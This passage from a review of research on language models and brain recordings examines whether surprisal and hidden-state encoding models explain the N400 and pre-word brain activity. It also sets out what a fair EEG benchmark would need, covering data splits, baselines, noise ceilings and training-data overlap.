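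The baseline argument doesn't depend on why surprisal fits the N400. Trott and colleagues accept that surprisal partly reflects frequency and the age at which people learn a word, and they don't claim that surprisal causes the response. The reason matters much more for a benchmark, because if GPT-3 fits the N400 partly by capturing frequency or association, a better fit doesn't necessarily mean more human-like predictions. Text alone also can't fully explain the N400, which responds to whether pictures, gestures and sounds fit their context too.

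### Hidden states and the way researchers split data

These alternatives are harder to exclude for encoding models based on hidden states. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared the brain scores of 43 models on three datasets. GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, did best and reached the noise ceiling on one dataset. Models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain is predicting too.

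Two reanalyses by largely the same team dispute this: *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) and *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). Both use the same three datasets, none of which is scalp EEG. Two are fMRI recordings of people reading short passages or listening to stories. The third is electrocorticography (ECoG), recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain while five patients read 52 sentences.

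Schrimpf and colleagues assigned samples to the training and test data at random. The regression could therefore be trained on the response to the second sentence of a passage and tested on the response to the third. As with neighboring EEG samples, this leaks information about the test data into the training data.

To measure the size of the problem, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contains no information about words. It represents each sentence as a list of numbers that overlaps only with the lists of neighboring sentences in the same passage. With random splits, this predictor had higher brain scores than GPT2-XL on the passages. It accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the two passage experiments. Hadidi and colleagues found that it accounted for more than half in the ECoG data and nearly all in the stories. When the researchers kept whole passages,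 sentences or stories together when splitting the data, the predictor necessarily scored zero.

Changing the split also changed the comparisons between layers and between models. Random splits favored GPT2-XL's early and late layers on the passages, while holding out whole passages favored its middle layers. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores remained only if the comparison included simple word vectors, which do poorly at both. Among the models that use context, the better predictors no longer had reliably higher brain scores.

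### What simple features explain

Even with better splits, simple features explained most of what GPT2-XL did. To calculate the overlap, Feghhi and colleagues compared the variance explained (R²) by the simple features, by the language model, and by both together:

share accounted for = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_model

If the simple features explain 2.8% of the variance, GPT2-XL explains 3.0%, and both together explain 3.4%, then GPT2-XL adds 0.6 percentage points beyond the simple features. The simple features therefore account for 1 − 0.6/3.0, or 80%, of the variance GPT2-XL explains. The table gives the actual shares for the two passage experiments as each set of features is added.

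| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| Plus the sense of each word in its sentence | 86% | 93% |
| Plus grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

A predictor that barely uses context therefore accounts for most of GPT2-XL's brain score on the passages. In the ECoG data, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of the model's score on its own. Hadidi and colleagues found similar results with three other language models.

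Sentence length and position also explain why untrained models, whose weights are random numbers, had surprisingly high brain scores. These two features accounted for 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained in one passage experiment and 100% in the other. Some researchers had concluded from such scores that the design of transformers makes them brain-like even before training. Each sentence was represented by the sum of its tokens' hidden states. The random network shifts every token's hidden state in the same direction on average, so the sum grows with sentence length. GPT-2 also adds a fixed list of numbers for each position in the text, which gives sentences at the same position similar sums.

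Removing the effect of position may also remove some real language processing. Activity in many of the ECoG electrodes rises from word to word as a reader builds up the meaning of a sentence, and Hadidi and colleagues say they can't tell this rise apart from a response to position. They also limit their conclusions to these three datasets. Only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings had split the data at random. Studies with longer stories and more data often find higher brain scores for better next-word predictors.

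*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025), which cites Feghhi and colleagues, partly defends brain scores by arguing that the match between models and brains is specific to human language. If so, the scores depend on something the models learned from language, not just on the large number of features. But simple word vectors also contain information learned from language, so this doesn't answer the criticism that such vectors account for most of the score. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses stricter methods than earlier work, keeping passages and stories together when splitting three of its four datasets and averaging over all layers instead of choosing the best one.

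Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, went further than the two reanalyses and tested hidden states on recordings from ECoG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), the magnetic counterpart of EEG. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a baseline of simple features, but none also beat the best of a set of stricter controls, such as random features or the model's own features shifted in time.

This result is less damaging than it sounds. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with the recordings, so there were few correlations for the controls to explain. Using the best of about eight controls also makes the test stricter, because the highest of eight noisy scores will be above average by chance. And one control swapped the labels of the model's layers, so it kept real information from the model.

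### Which criticisms apply to surprisal

Random splits are much less of a problem for surprisal than for hidden states. A regression on hidden states has enough weights to learn which samples belong to the same passage, but a regression with surprisal has only one weight for it, which applies to every word. The similarity of neighboring responses can still make an effect of surprisal look more certain than it is. Yan and Jaeger corrected for this in their regressions.

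Length and position affect surprisal directly, but they are easy to include as controls. A less obvious influence is the number of tokens in a word, which affects surprisal even in an untrained model. A model with random weights gives roughly the same probability to every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token has a surprisal of about 15.6 bits, so a word split into two tokens has 31.2. Rare and long words have more tokens, so an untrained model would assign them higher surprisal, which could fit the N400 in ordinary text if the controls for frequency and length were poor. This can't explain Michaelov and colleagues' results, because every final word in their experiment was a single token.

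Word vectors can account for brain scores, and this criticism of brain scores is the closest to the dispute over association. For the N400, surprisal did far better than similarity scores from word vectors, which explained nothing more once surprisal was included. GPT2-XL's hidden states had no such advantage over word vectors on the passages. A direct comparison also suggests that surprisal and brain scores measure different things. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) used fMRI recordings of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Hidden states predicted brain activity in all three languages, but surprisal calculated across the layers didn't follow the same pattern as the brain scores. High brain scores are therefore poor evidence that the brain predicts words, and their weaknesses don't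 count against the link between surprisal and the N400.

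## Does a good fit show that people and models predict in the same way?

Surprisal predicts the N400 better than word frequency or similarity between word vectors, so the fit is probably evidence about what readers expect. It is much weaker evidence that people and models form expectations in the same way, because the regression uses only one number from the model for each word. The N400 also occurs after the word appears, so even a perfect fit would not show whether readers had predicted anything beforehand. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of prediction in brain activity before a word begins, and they disagree about whether they have found any.

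### One number per word

In surprisal theory, only a word's probability matters, a property Levy calls the "causal bottleneck". *surprisal is Not a Theory* quotes a 2020 paper by Futrell and colleagues that considers this an advantage and calls the theory "representation-agnostic". Surprisal measures the work of updating one's beliefs about whatever representation underlies the words, whether a grammatical tree or a list of numbers. We therefore can't tell from the N400 which representation a reader uses.

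The regression weakens the test further because it fits the weight for surprisal to the data. Suppose one model gives "paint" a probability of 0.30 and "dog" 0.003, and a second model gives them the squares of these, 0.09 and 0.000009. The surprisals are 1.7 and 8.4 bits in the first model and 3.5 and 16.8 bits in the second. If the second model squares the probability of every word in the text and puts its remaining probability on words that never appear, its surprisals are always exactly double the first model's. The regression then halves the weight, and the two models fit the N400 equally well, although the first gives "paint" more than three times the probability that the second does.

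Surprisal also depends only on the probability of the word that appeared. A reader might expect "paint" and "cement" equally after "Don't touch the wet", while a model expects "paint" and "floor" equally. If the sentence ends with "paint", the N400 can't show the difference. Sentences from novels have only one ending each, so they rarely test more than one of the words a reader expects.

Asking people to guess the next word is a more direct test of whether they predict the same words as a model. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022), 50 people tried to guess each of the 5,113 words in a podcast transcript. On average, 28% of their guesses were right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The share of people who guessed a word correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave it, and at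 0.46 when GPT-2 could use only the previous two words. GPT-2's top guess matched the most common human guess 49.1% of the time, so people and GPT-2 largely agree on which words are predictable but often differ on which word is most likely.

### Similar predictions, different workings

Even complete agreement on the next word wouldn't show that people and models reach it by the same steps. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (July 2026) makes this point by comparing three transformers of similar size with each other. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M predict the next word from the preceding ones, while RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words from the context on both sides.

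The first experiment used about 52,000 completions that people had given for 3,085 sentences. GPT-2 and Pythia assigned very similar final probabilities to these completions (correlation 0.92), but the logit lens showed that the probabilities changed differently across the layers. In Pythia, they rose gradually from layer to layer. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, they changed sharply at the last layer. The second experiment measured how many of each layer's top ten predictions were real words. Pythia's share started near zero and leveled off at a high value around layer 10 of 13. GPT-2's share was fairly high throughout, apart from a dip just before the end. RoBERTa's top predictions were mostly words in the early layers, fragments and punctuation in the middle, and words again at the end.

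Some of these differences probably come from the logit lens itself. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same table of numbers to turn tokens into hidden states and back, but Pythia uses a separate table for each step. Reading Pythia's early layers with its output table therefore gives strings of brackets, and the paper gives this as the likely reason for the low share of words there. A tuned lens might show that the models are more alike. But the argument doesn't depend on the size of the differences, because GPT-2 and Pythia would fit the N400 almost equally well on these sentences no matter how differently they worked.

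Defenders of surprisal theory can reply that it describes what a reader computes, not how, so it was never meant to distinguish between mechanisms. The paper accepts that many mechanisms can carry out the same computation, but it criticizes researchers who calculate surprisal from dozens of models, pick the best-fitting one and treat the fit as an explanation.

One of its examples is the Natural Stories Corpus, a collection of reading times that more than 120 papers have cited. In May 2025 the corpus's maintainers announced that the reading times in the original release were misaligned by one word. Surprisal had still fitted them well, which makes sense because a surprising word often slows reading of the next word too. This shows that researchers can get a good fit while being wrong about which word they are explaining.

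People might also base their predictions on different information than language models do. Zyryanov, Pierz and Oganian (2026) argue in *Word meaning, not co-occurrence statistics, is essential for predictive language processing* that human prediction needs the meanings of words, whereas language models rely only on which words occur together. If they are right, the good fit of surprisal to brain responses reflects similar predictions made from different information.

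### "A" kite or "an" airplane

Better surprisal values can't settle the dispute between the access and integration accounts, because a small N400 doesn't show whether the reader had activated the word's meaning before the word appeared. Researchers need to measure a response to the prediction before the predicted word appears.

DeLong, Urbach and Kutas (2005), in *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity*, used the English articles "a" and "an" to test whether readers predict upcoming words. Participants read sentences such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", followed by "a kite" or "an airplane". Most people expect "kite". "A" and "an" mean the same thing, so "an" should be no harder to fit into the sentence. A larger N400 to "an" would therefore suggest that readers already expected a word that begins with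 a consonant. The researchers found that the N400 to the article shrank as the article's cloze probability rose, and the same held for the noun.

Nieuwland and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, repeated the 2005 experiment in nine laboratories. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen later used the recordings to compare cloze with language models. The effect on nouns replicated, but the effect on articles wasn't significant. Further analysis suggested that the article effect might not be zero but was probably far smaller than the 2005 study had reported, and too small to detect without a very large sample. In 2020, Urbach, DeLong and colleagues combined their original data with two later experiments and again found an effect of the article's predictability, which they described as small. The two sides therefore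 disagree less about the size of the effect than about whether theories of prediction were right to rely on it so heavily.

Readers could strongly predict "kite" and still show only a small effect, because "an" could be followed by "old kite". Even a large effect wouldn't prove that readers had "kite" in mind. "Fly a" is more common than "fly an", so someone who had learned only which words follow each other might find "an" surprising without expecting any particular noun.

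Other researchers have looked for signs, before a word appears, of what people predict. Wang and colleagues found that EEG patterns just before a highly predictable noun differed according to whether the noun named something animate. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, point out that the experiment left a one-second gap before the noun. The gap makes the signal easier to detect, but it may also encourage people to guess deliberately, which they have no time to do in normal conversation.

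### Brain activity before a word

Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people predict words while listening to natural speech. Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes in place on or in the brain, listened to the same 30-minute podcast that the guessers had read. Nobody asked them to predict anything. The researchers used regression to predict the activity at each electrode from each word's GloVe vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs. They fitted a separate regression every 25 ms, starting well before the word began. For the word "monkeys", the regression for −400 ms predicted the brain activity 400 ms before the speaker began to say it.

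The predictions were most accurate 150 to 200 ms after a word began, but they were better than chance as early as 800 ms before the word began. With GPT-2 hidden states instead of GloVe vectors, they were better than chance up to four seconds before. This earlier result is harder to interpret because a hidden state also contains information about the preceding words, which the listener had already heard.

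Goldstein and colleagues tested whether static vectors could have a similar problem. Neighboring words are related, so a word's vector might predict earlier activity just because it resembles the previous word's vector. The effect remained when they removed the information that each vector shared with the previous one. It also remained when they replaced the vectors with random numbers that identified each word but carried no meaning, and removed pairs of words that occurred more than once in the podcast.

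When GPT-2 guessed the next word wrong, the vector of its guess fitted the listeners' brain activity before the word, and the vector of the actual word fitted the activity after it. For example, after "our story begins deep in the", GPT-2 predicted "ocean", but the next word was "rainforest". Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the listeners' brains had been predicting too. They accept that brains and language models process words by different mechanisms, but argue that both predict the next word before it arrives, compare the prediction with the actual word, and represent words in a way that depends on context.

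Overall activity before a word began was also higher when GPT-2 was more certain about what would come next. Bernstein Network's *Language processing* (2026) describes a German study of natural listening that also found a rise in activity before words. These rises are weaker evidence than the wrong guesses, because they don't show what the brain was representing. Activity just before a word is also a response to the previous word, and the words that come before predictable words may differ from those that come before unpredictable ones.

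### Is the brain predicting, or the regression?

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, argue that the same results would appear if the brain predicted nothing. Suppose the brain responds only to the word it is hearing, and some feature of that word has a correlation of 0.15 with the response. If the feature also has a correlation of 0.4 between neighboring words, the next word's feature will have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.06, with the response to the current word. The next word appears to influence the brain before anyone has said it, but only because its feature is correlated with the current word's.

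To find out whether this happens in practice, they ran the same analysis on two signals that can't predict anything. These were the series of word vectors and the sound of the speech, measured by its loudness and the energy in eight frequency bands. They compared these with two sets of MEG recordings. In one, three people each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. In the other, 27 people listened to an hour of computer-generated speech, which the experimenters had altered to reduce the links between neighboring sounds. The table shows whether each signal gave the two results that Goldstein and colleagues had treated as signs of prediction.

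| Signal predicted from the next word | Better than chance before the word | Better still if the word is predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity, natural speech | Yes | Yes |
| Brain activity, computer-generated speech | Yes | Not reliably |
| Sound of the natural speech | Yes | Yes |
| Sound of the computer-generated speech | Yes | No |
| Word vectors | Yes | Yes |

The brain activity showed the same pattern as the sound in both sets of recordings. The missing result for computer-generated speech could also be due to less data, since each of the 27 listeners heard fewer than a tenth as many words as each of the three listeners in the other set.

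The corrections that Goldstein and colleagues had used didn't remove the effect from the sound. Schönmann and colleagues explain why with the name "Sherlock Holmes". After everything that the vector for "Sherlock" predicts is subtracted from the vector for "Holmes", the remainder still identifies the word "Holmes", so the regression can relearn that the sound of "Sherlock" usually comes just before it. The correction removes the link between the two vectors, but the link between the words remains in the speech and in the brain of anyone who hears it. They got the same result when they repeated the tests on the podcast from the 2022 study.

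In the reviews published with the paper, one reviewer asked whether learning these links is simply what prediction means, since people are good at picking up statistical patterns. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a recording of speech contains the same patterns but predicts nothing. Another reviewer objected that the paper shows these links could produce the effect, but not that they produce all of it. Schönmann and colleagues agreed, and said they were judging a method, not whether people predict. They proposed that brain activity before a word should count as evidence of prediction only if it is more strongly related to the word than the speech sound is.

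The proposed standard may be too strict. On the 2022 podcast, the correlations for sound were higher than those the original study reported for the brain, but a sound recording contains very little noise and a brain recording contains a lot. This difference alone could easily make a brain that did predict score lower than the sound. A fairer comparison would first divide the brain's score by its noise ceiling.

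The analysis of wrong guesses is the hardest of the 2022 results to explain without prediction, because the guessed word never occurred. But GPT-2 calculated its guess from the preceding words, so the guess also contains information about them. For example, the guess "ocean" is related to "deep", which the listener had just heard. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the vectors of GPT-2's wrong guesses also predict the sound of the speech before the word.

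### Do predictions and words share a code?

Azizpour and colleagues analyzed the Sherlock Holmes and podcast recordings. In both, a word's hidden state predicted brain activity up to a second before the word, even after they removed the influence of the previous eight words. They then asked whether the activity before a word resembled the activity after it, as one would expect if the brain had activated the word early.

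An ordinary encoding model can't answer this, because researchers fit a new regression for every moment, and each can use different weights. The method they used, temporal generalization, takes the weights from one moment and tests them at another:

R(t₁, t₂) = correlation between X · w(t₁) and y(t₂)

X contains the word features, w(t₁) is the set of weights fitted at time t₁, and y(t₂) is the activity recorded at time t₂. When t₁ = t₂, R is the ordinary brain score. Azizpour and colleagues calculated R for every pair of 151 time points, from two seconds before a word to two seconds after it.

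Suppose that 300 ms after a word, the signal at one sensor rises if the word names a living thing. If the signal also rises before the word when a listener expects a living thing, regression weights fitted at 300 ms will predict the earlier activity too. Suppose instead that the signal before the word depends on whether a noun is likely to come next. A regression fitted to the earlier activity would still do well, because the word's features include whether it is a noun, but the weights from 300 ms would fail because the pattern is different.

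In the recordings, the weights from about 300 ms, where brain scores were highest, predicted activity only in a short period just before the word. This overlap accounted for at most 400 ms of the effect. The researchers then removed everything in the earlier activity that was correlated with the later activity. This necessarily eliminated the overlap, but the ordinary brain scores for the period before the word stayed largely intact. They concluded that the activity before a word isn't an early version of the response to it.

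One of the reviewers of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* objected that the brain needn't use the same code for a prediction as for the word itself. It might represent an expected word in a compressed or abstract form, or as a set of probabilities over many words, and convert this into a different pattern when the word arrives. The result would then rule out only the idea that the brain produces its response to a word before the word arrives. The recordings give this objection some support, because the code also kept changing after the word had begun. If weights don't carry over well from one moment to another while a person is processing a word, we can't expect them to carry over to the time before it.

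In their reply, Azizpour and colleagues accept this limit but point to a second test. An earlier fMRI study by Caucheteux and colleagues found that brain scores rose when the regression included the vectors of upcoming words along with the current word's. In the MEG and podcast recordings, adding the next word made no difference until listeners heard it, though adding the previous word did help. This test allows a prediction to have a different code, because the regression can give the next word any weights. The result also fits Schönmann and colleagues' explanation that the next word's vector predicts activity only because it is related to the current word. If so, it should add nothing once the regression includes the current word.

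The second test also has a gap, because it uses the word that came next and listeners often expect a different one. People who guessed the podcast's words were right only 28% of the time, so for most words the regression tested for the wrong prediction. Using the guessed words instead would be a fairer test of the idea that brains predict, but it would bring back the problem that guesses carry information about the preceding words.

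### Why language models might match the brain without prediction

In *Language Models* (2026), a commentary on the work of Schönmann and colleagues, Antonello concludes that encoding models show only correlations and that claims about how the brain works also need experiments that test causes. Nastase, a co-author of the 2022 podcast study, warns in *Open reviews* (2025) against the opposite mistake, treating flaws in particular analyses as proof that encoding models are useless. The warning was about how some researchers split their data, but it applies here too, because a regression can show that the brain represents something about a word's meaning even if it can't show that the brain predicted the word.

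Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?*, offer a different explanation of why models that predict the next word better often have higher brain scores. They found this pattern in fMRI recordings of people who had listened to five hours of stories, but they don't take it as a sign that the brain shares the models' goal. To predict words well, a network has to learn many useful features of language, such as parts of speech, topics and the relations between words. A brain needs these features to understand a story, whether or not it predicts the next word. The network and the brain would then match because they had learned the same features.

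Two of their results support this. The ability to predict the next word was neither the only nor the best explanation of why some representations matched the brain better than others. And within a language model, the hidden states that best predicted the next word matched the brain worse than others did. If a shared goal produced the match, those hidden states should match best. A defender of prediction could answer that a model's last layers prepare a choice among tokens, while a brain may predict meanings or topics instead of exact words. The middle layers would then be the better comparison even for a brain that predicts constantly.

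This explanation applies less directly to the N400, because surprisal gives the regression no features to choose from. Kuribayashi and colleagues' tuned-lens results for the sentences from novels also linked the N400 most closely to the models' last layers. The N400 therefore seems to depend on how predictable a word is, not just on features that a good language model happens to learn. But a listener who never predicts upcoming words could produce the same result if the context makes likely words easier to understand once they arrive.

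## What would a fair N400 or P200 benchmark require?

A fair benchmark would score every language model on the same recordings, with the same controls. Most N400 studies use their own recordings, models and controls, which makes their results hard to compare. *EEGym* (Hutchinson, Baek and Cy, 2026), a student project for a graduate course at MIT, is the closest attempt so far at a standard test.

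### What EEGym tested

Hutchinson and colleagues pooled three public datasets with 98 readers and 45,879 responses to single words. One is Frank and colleagues' recordings of sentences from novels. Another is Michaelov and colleagues' experiment with sentence endings such as "rest", "sun" and "airlines". The third is a 2021 experiment by Ryskin and colleagues, in which 24 people read sentences such as "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing" followed by a fitting or unfitting word. Because equipment differs between laboratories, Hutchinson and colleagues rescaled the voltages in each experiment to the same mean and spread.

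They tested three sizes of GPT-2, five of Pythia and five of Qwen3, a 2025 family from Alibaba. Each Qwen3 model came in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. For every model, they fitted a regression with word frequency, length and position, then measured how much adding one more predictor improved the AIC.

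| Predictor added | AIC difference |
|---|---|
| Surprisal from the last layer | Above 150 for all models except the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen3, which was slightly lower |
| Surprisal from the layer that best fitted the other two datasets (GPT-2 and Pythia only) | Above 150 |
| Shallow surprisal | 2 to 8, and significant only for some models |
| Change in the hidden-state numbers that respond most to language | Below 0 |
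| Change in the Sentence Gestalt network's state | Below 0 |

Surprisal from larger models fitted better. Among the 13 base models, the AIC difference correlated at 0.68 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The result agrees with Michaelov and Bergen's Pythia study, but the two studies aren't independent because they share a model family and two experiments.

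The poor scores for shallow surprisal and representation change are more unexpected, because both had predicted the N400 in earlier work. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that the earlier analyses didn't control for word frequency, length and position. Shallow surprisal even had an advantage, because one of its settings was fitted to Ryskin's data, which are part of the test. But Li and Futrell designed it for sentences with errors, and most of EEGym's data come from ordinary sentences. If each reader saw only one version of each test sentence, as is usual, the two controlled experiments contributed at most 10,090 trials, less than a quarter of the total. A measure that works only on unusual sentences can therefore look poor when a single score covers all the data.

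### The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction-tuned Qwen3 models fitted the N400 clearly worse than base models of the same size. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that training a model to give answers people like doesn't make it process language more like people do.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, compared 26 base and instruction-tuned models on reading times and found that tuning often makes models worse at predicting ordinary text. Tuning raised the smallest Llama 2 model's perplexity on newspaper editorials from 76 to 153. A tuned model has learned to answer requests, so its probabilities for the next word of a novel are less accurate. Telling the models to predict the next word didn't change the result.

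The tuned models also fitted reading times worse than base models with the same perplexity in 32 of 34 comparisons, so their weaker text prediction doesn't fully explain the gap. However, tuning tended to make Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 worse, while the Falcon models got slightly better, so EEGym's result for Qwen3 may not hold for other models. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) also found that tuning generally didn't improve the fit to reading times, but Hutchinson and colleagues report that it slightly improved the fit to fMRI recordings. A benchmark should therefore score base and tuned versions separately and report their perplexity on the test sentences.

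### Recordings that researchers can reanalyze

The response to a single word is mostly noise, so a benchmark needs many trials from each reader. *Exploring the Utility of the Muse Headset for Capturing the N400* estimated how many are enough with a low-cost EEG headset. A person's average N400 reached a dependability of 0.70, a common standard for consistency, after 24 trials with related words and 27 with unrelated ones. Ryskin's readers would have seen about 40 sentences of each type and Michaelov's about 31, so both experiments probably meet this standard. The standard applies to a reader's average for one type of sentence, and the response to any one word remains far noisier.

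Researchers could also use more data than EEGym does. Nieuwland and colleagues' replication provides 25,849 responses to nouns from 334 readers, and Michaelov and Bergen drew on nine published experiments. *Revenge of the Fallen* analyzed six of those nine in the same way, with controls that EEGym lacks, such as the voltage just before the word and the word's concreteness.

Many datasets contain only one average voltage per word, which is an obstacle to a fair benchmark. The published N400 values from Nieuwland and colleagues cover 200 to 500 ms, while most others start at 300 ms. A window that starts at 200 ms can include part of the P200. With the full EEG, researchers could use the same window for every dataset. They would also need the full EEG for a P200 benchmark.

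Before scoring any model, researchers should check that the recordings show a known effect. Jia, for example, tested whether ECoG and MEG recordings showed a response to the start of each word. For the N400, the effect of cloze probability would serve the same purpose. The P200 has no equivalent, because studies disagree about whether surprising words make it larger or smaller.

### Why AIC differences don't transfer

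Hutchinson and colleagues call the AIC difference a "sample-size-penalised" measure, but the AIC penalizes only the number of predictors. If trials are independent, adding one predictor gives approximately

AIC difference = −N · ln(1 − R²) − 2 ≈ N · R² − 2

An AIC difference of 150 in 45,879 trials implies that the predictor explains about 0.33% of the remaining variation (R²), which is a correlation of 0.06. The same effect would give an AIC difference of only about 84 in Nieuwland's 25,849 trials.

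Within one dataset, the AIC difference is a reasonable way to rank models if they all have the same baseline regression. EEGym doesn't quite meet this condition. Its control for word length depends on how each model splits words into tokens, so the Qwen3 models have a different baseline than GPT-2 and Pythia.

Scores are comparable across datasets only if they account for both sample size and noise. Dividing the gain in log-likelihood by the number of observations removes the effect of sample size, and Kuribayashi and colleagues did this for reading times. But they first averaged the times over readers, which reduces the noise. If researchers averaged EEGym-like responses over 24 readers of the same words, R² would rise from 0.33% to about 7%. The gain per observation would be 23 times as large, although the AIC difference would stay near 145.

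### A noise ceiling from different readers

EEGym has no noise ceiling, so nobody can tell whether a correlation of 0.06 is close to the best possible or leaves a lot to explain. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the usual estimates and checks them with simulated recordings. It finds that the estimates are often too low, especially when they are based on recordings from different people, as they usually are for the N400.

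A common estimate of the ceiling is the correlation between one reader's responses and the average of everyone else's. Suppose the true ceiling for single trials is 0.10 and 24 readers have identical underlying responses. The estimate would be only 0.04, because the average of the other 23 still contains noise. Adding readers would fix this, but it would not correct for real differences between people. If half the readers responded only to surprisal and half only to an unrelated property of the words, the estimate would never rise above 0.07, even with thousands of readers. A model with separate weights for each reader could score 0.10 and appear to reach 140% of the ceiling.

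Including the reader's own responses in the average gives a higher estimate of the ceiling, which researchers often treat as an upper bound. Maier and colleagues show that this estimate can be too low when readers differ. In their simulations, it fell below the true ceiling once there were about eight people.

They recommend reporting an interval in such cases, because the true ceiling is between the estimated lower bound and 1. If the raw correlation is 0.06 and the lower bound is 0.12, the model achieves between 6% and 50% of the possible score. This interval would rule out claims that the model fully explains the N400, but it wouldn't affect the ranking of models on the same data. Maier and colleagues tested only responses to pictures and a television episode, so researchers still need to measure how much N400s differ between readers.

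The designers of a benchmark also have to choose which ceiling to use. A personalized model could predict differences between readers, but a test of how human-like a model is might count only what most readers share. Maier and colleagues note that this would lower the ceiling.

### Baselines and held-out sentences

Surprisal follows word frequency more closely in some models than in others. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) found that the correlation was strongest in the smallest Pythia model, early in its training, and weakened with size and further training. A poor control for frequency would therefore favor small models. In EEGym, however, larger models did better, so word frequency is unlikely to explain that trend.

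A fair benchmark would report how much each model adds to an n-gram baseline. EEGym doesn't compare its models with n-gram surprisal. In Frank and colleagues' sentences, four-word n-grams achieved more than half the gain of the largest GPT-2, so short word sequences might account for much of an AIC difference above 150. A fair benchmark would also include human ratings, which predicted the N400 in those sentences better than any model de Varda and colleagues tested.

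These comparisons should use sentences held out when fitting the regression. This matters most for hidden states, because random splits inflate their scores, as Feghhi and colleagues found. In an experiment with several endings per sentence, all versions of a sentence should stay on the same side of the split, since they share almost all their words.

Researchers also need to test any choice based on the scores, such as which layer to use, on held-out data. EEGym handles this well by choosing the layer on two datasets and testing it on the third.

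### Scoring the pattern across sentences

Ryskin's experiment is a good test of whether a model captures the differences between sentence types. *A unified information-theoretic model of EEG signatures of human language processing* (2022) lists the effects of the experiment's four endings for a sentence about a storyteller. Compared with "anecdote", "hearse" produced a larger N400. "Antidote" produced a smaller N400 effect than "hearse" and also a P600 effect, while the ungrammatical "anecdotes" produced only a P600 effect.

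Suppose, using invented numbers, that the N400 effects are 0 µV for "anecdotes", −1 µV for "antidote" and −2 µV for "hearse", and that a model gives all three words the same high surprisal. The regression would predict −1 µV for each, which is right only for "antidote". With 3,840 trials and 10 µV of noise, surprisal would still improve the AIC by about 5 and be significant at p < 0.01, so the model would succeed on the overall score.

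EEGym already includes these sentences but scores only the overall fit. A better benchmark would also average the predicted and recorded voltages for each sentence type and check the differences between types, as Krieger and colleagues did for three German experiments. It would also include sentences like the menu stories, which separate association from expectancy better than EEGym's sentences do. This is difficult because, as Hutchinson and colleagues note, many important N400 studies reported only averages for each condition. Averages are enough to check how the sentence types rank by voltage, but not to fit a regression to single trials.

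### Sentences that models haven't seen

If a model has seen the test sentences during training, its surprisals for them will be too low. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, checked five collections of reading times for this problem. They searched Pythia's training text and an open imitation of GPT-2's for the longest matching sequence from each passage. Only one collection, the Provo Corpus, had passages that appeared in full, and most of those occurred fewer than ten times.

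Oh and colleagues trained three small models on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any test passage. The larger models still fitted reading times worse, so leaked passages don't explain that trend. Deliberately training the models on the passages worsened the fit, especially for the larger models. Leakage could therefore make large models look less human-like than they are.

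N400 sentences may not be equally safe from overlap with a model's training text. Frank's sentences have only 5 to 15 words, so a shared sequence of 11 tokens could be a whole sentence. The sentences are also public, often in the same files as the brain responses, and companies may train later models on those files. Checking for overlap requires access to the training text, which OpenAI never released for GPT-2. The safest solution is to write new sentences regularly and keep some private, which means recording new EEG each time.

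### Should the best predictor of text win?

The model that predicts text best will not necessarily have the highest score. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) proves that for any pattern of processing difficulty, there is a language model whose surprisal reproduces it. A designer who knew the human responses could build such a model by giving each word in the test the probability that produces the right surprisal, and putting the remaining probability on words that never appear. Its perfect fit would not show that it predicts text well.

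Surprisal theory becomes testable when the probabilities come from something other than the brain data. According to the paper, researchers have usually assumed that the right model is the one that best matches the text it learned from, so models that predict text better should also fit human data better. Beyond a certain size, however, larger models fit reading times worse, which contradicts this assumption. N400 results have mostly supported it so far.

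The assumption could still fail for the N400 where a model has learned facts that many readers don't know, such as Elvis Presley's birthplace. For reading times, Oh and Linzen propose having participants read sentences about real people and places, then fill out a questionnaire about what they already knew. The same experiment with EEG would show whether a model's surprisals match the N400s of readers who know the facts or of those who don't.

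A benchmark therefore shouldn't count text prediction toward the score. It should report perplexity next to the fit to human responses, so researchers can see when the two diverge.

### Which models can researchers test?

Calculating surprisal requires the probability a model assigns to a particular word after a particular text. Anyone who can download a model's weights can calculate this probability, which is why EEGym uses GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen3. Companies usually offer their strongest models only through an online interface, which may not provide these probabilities.

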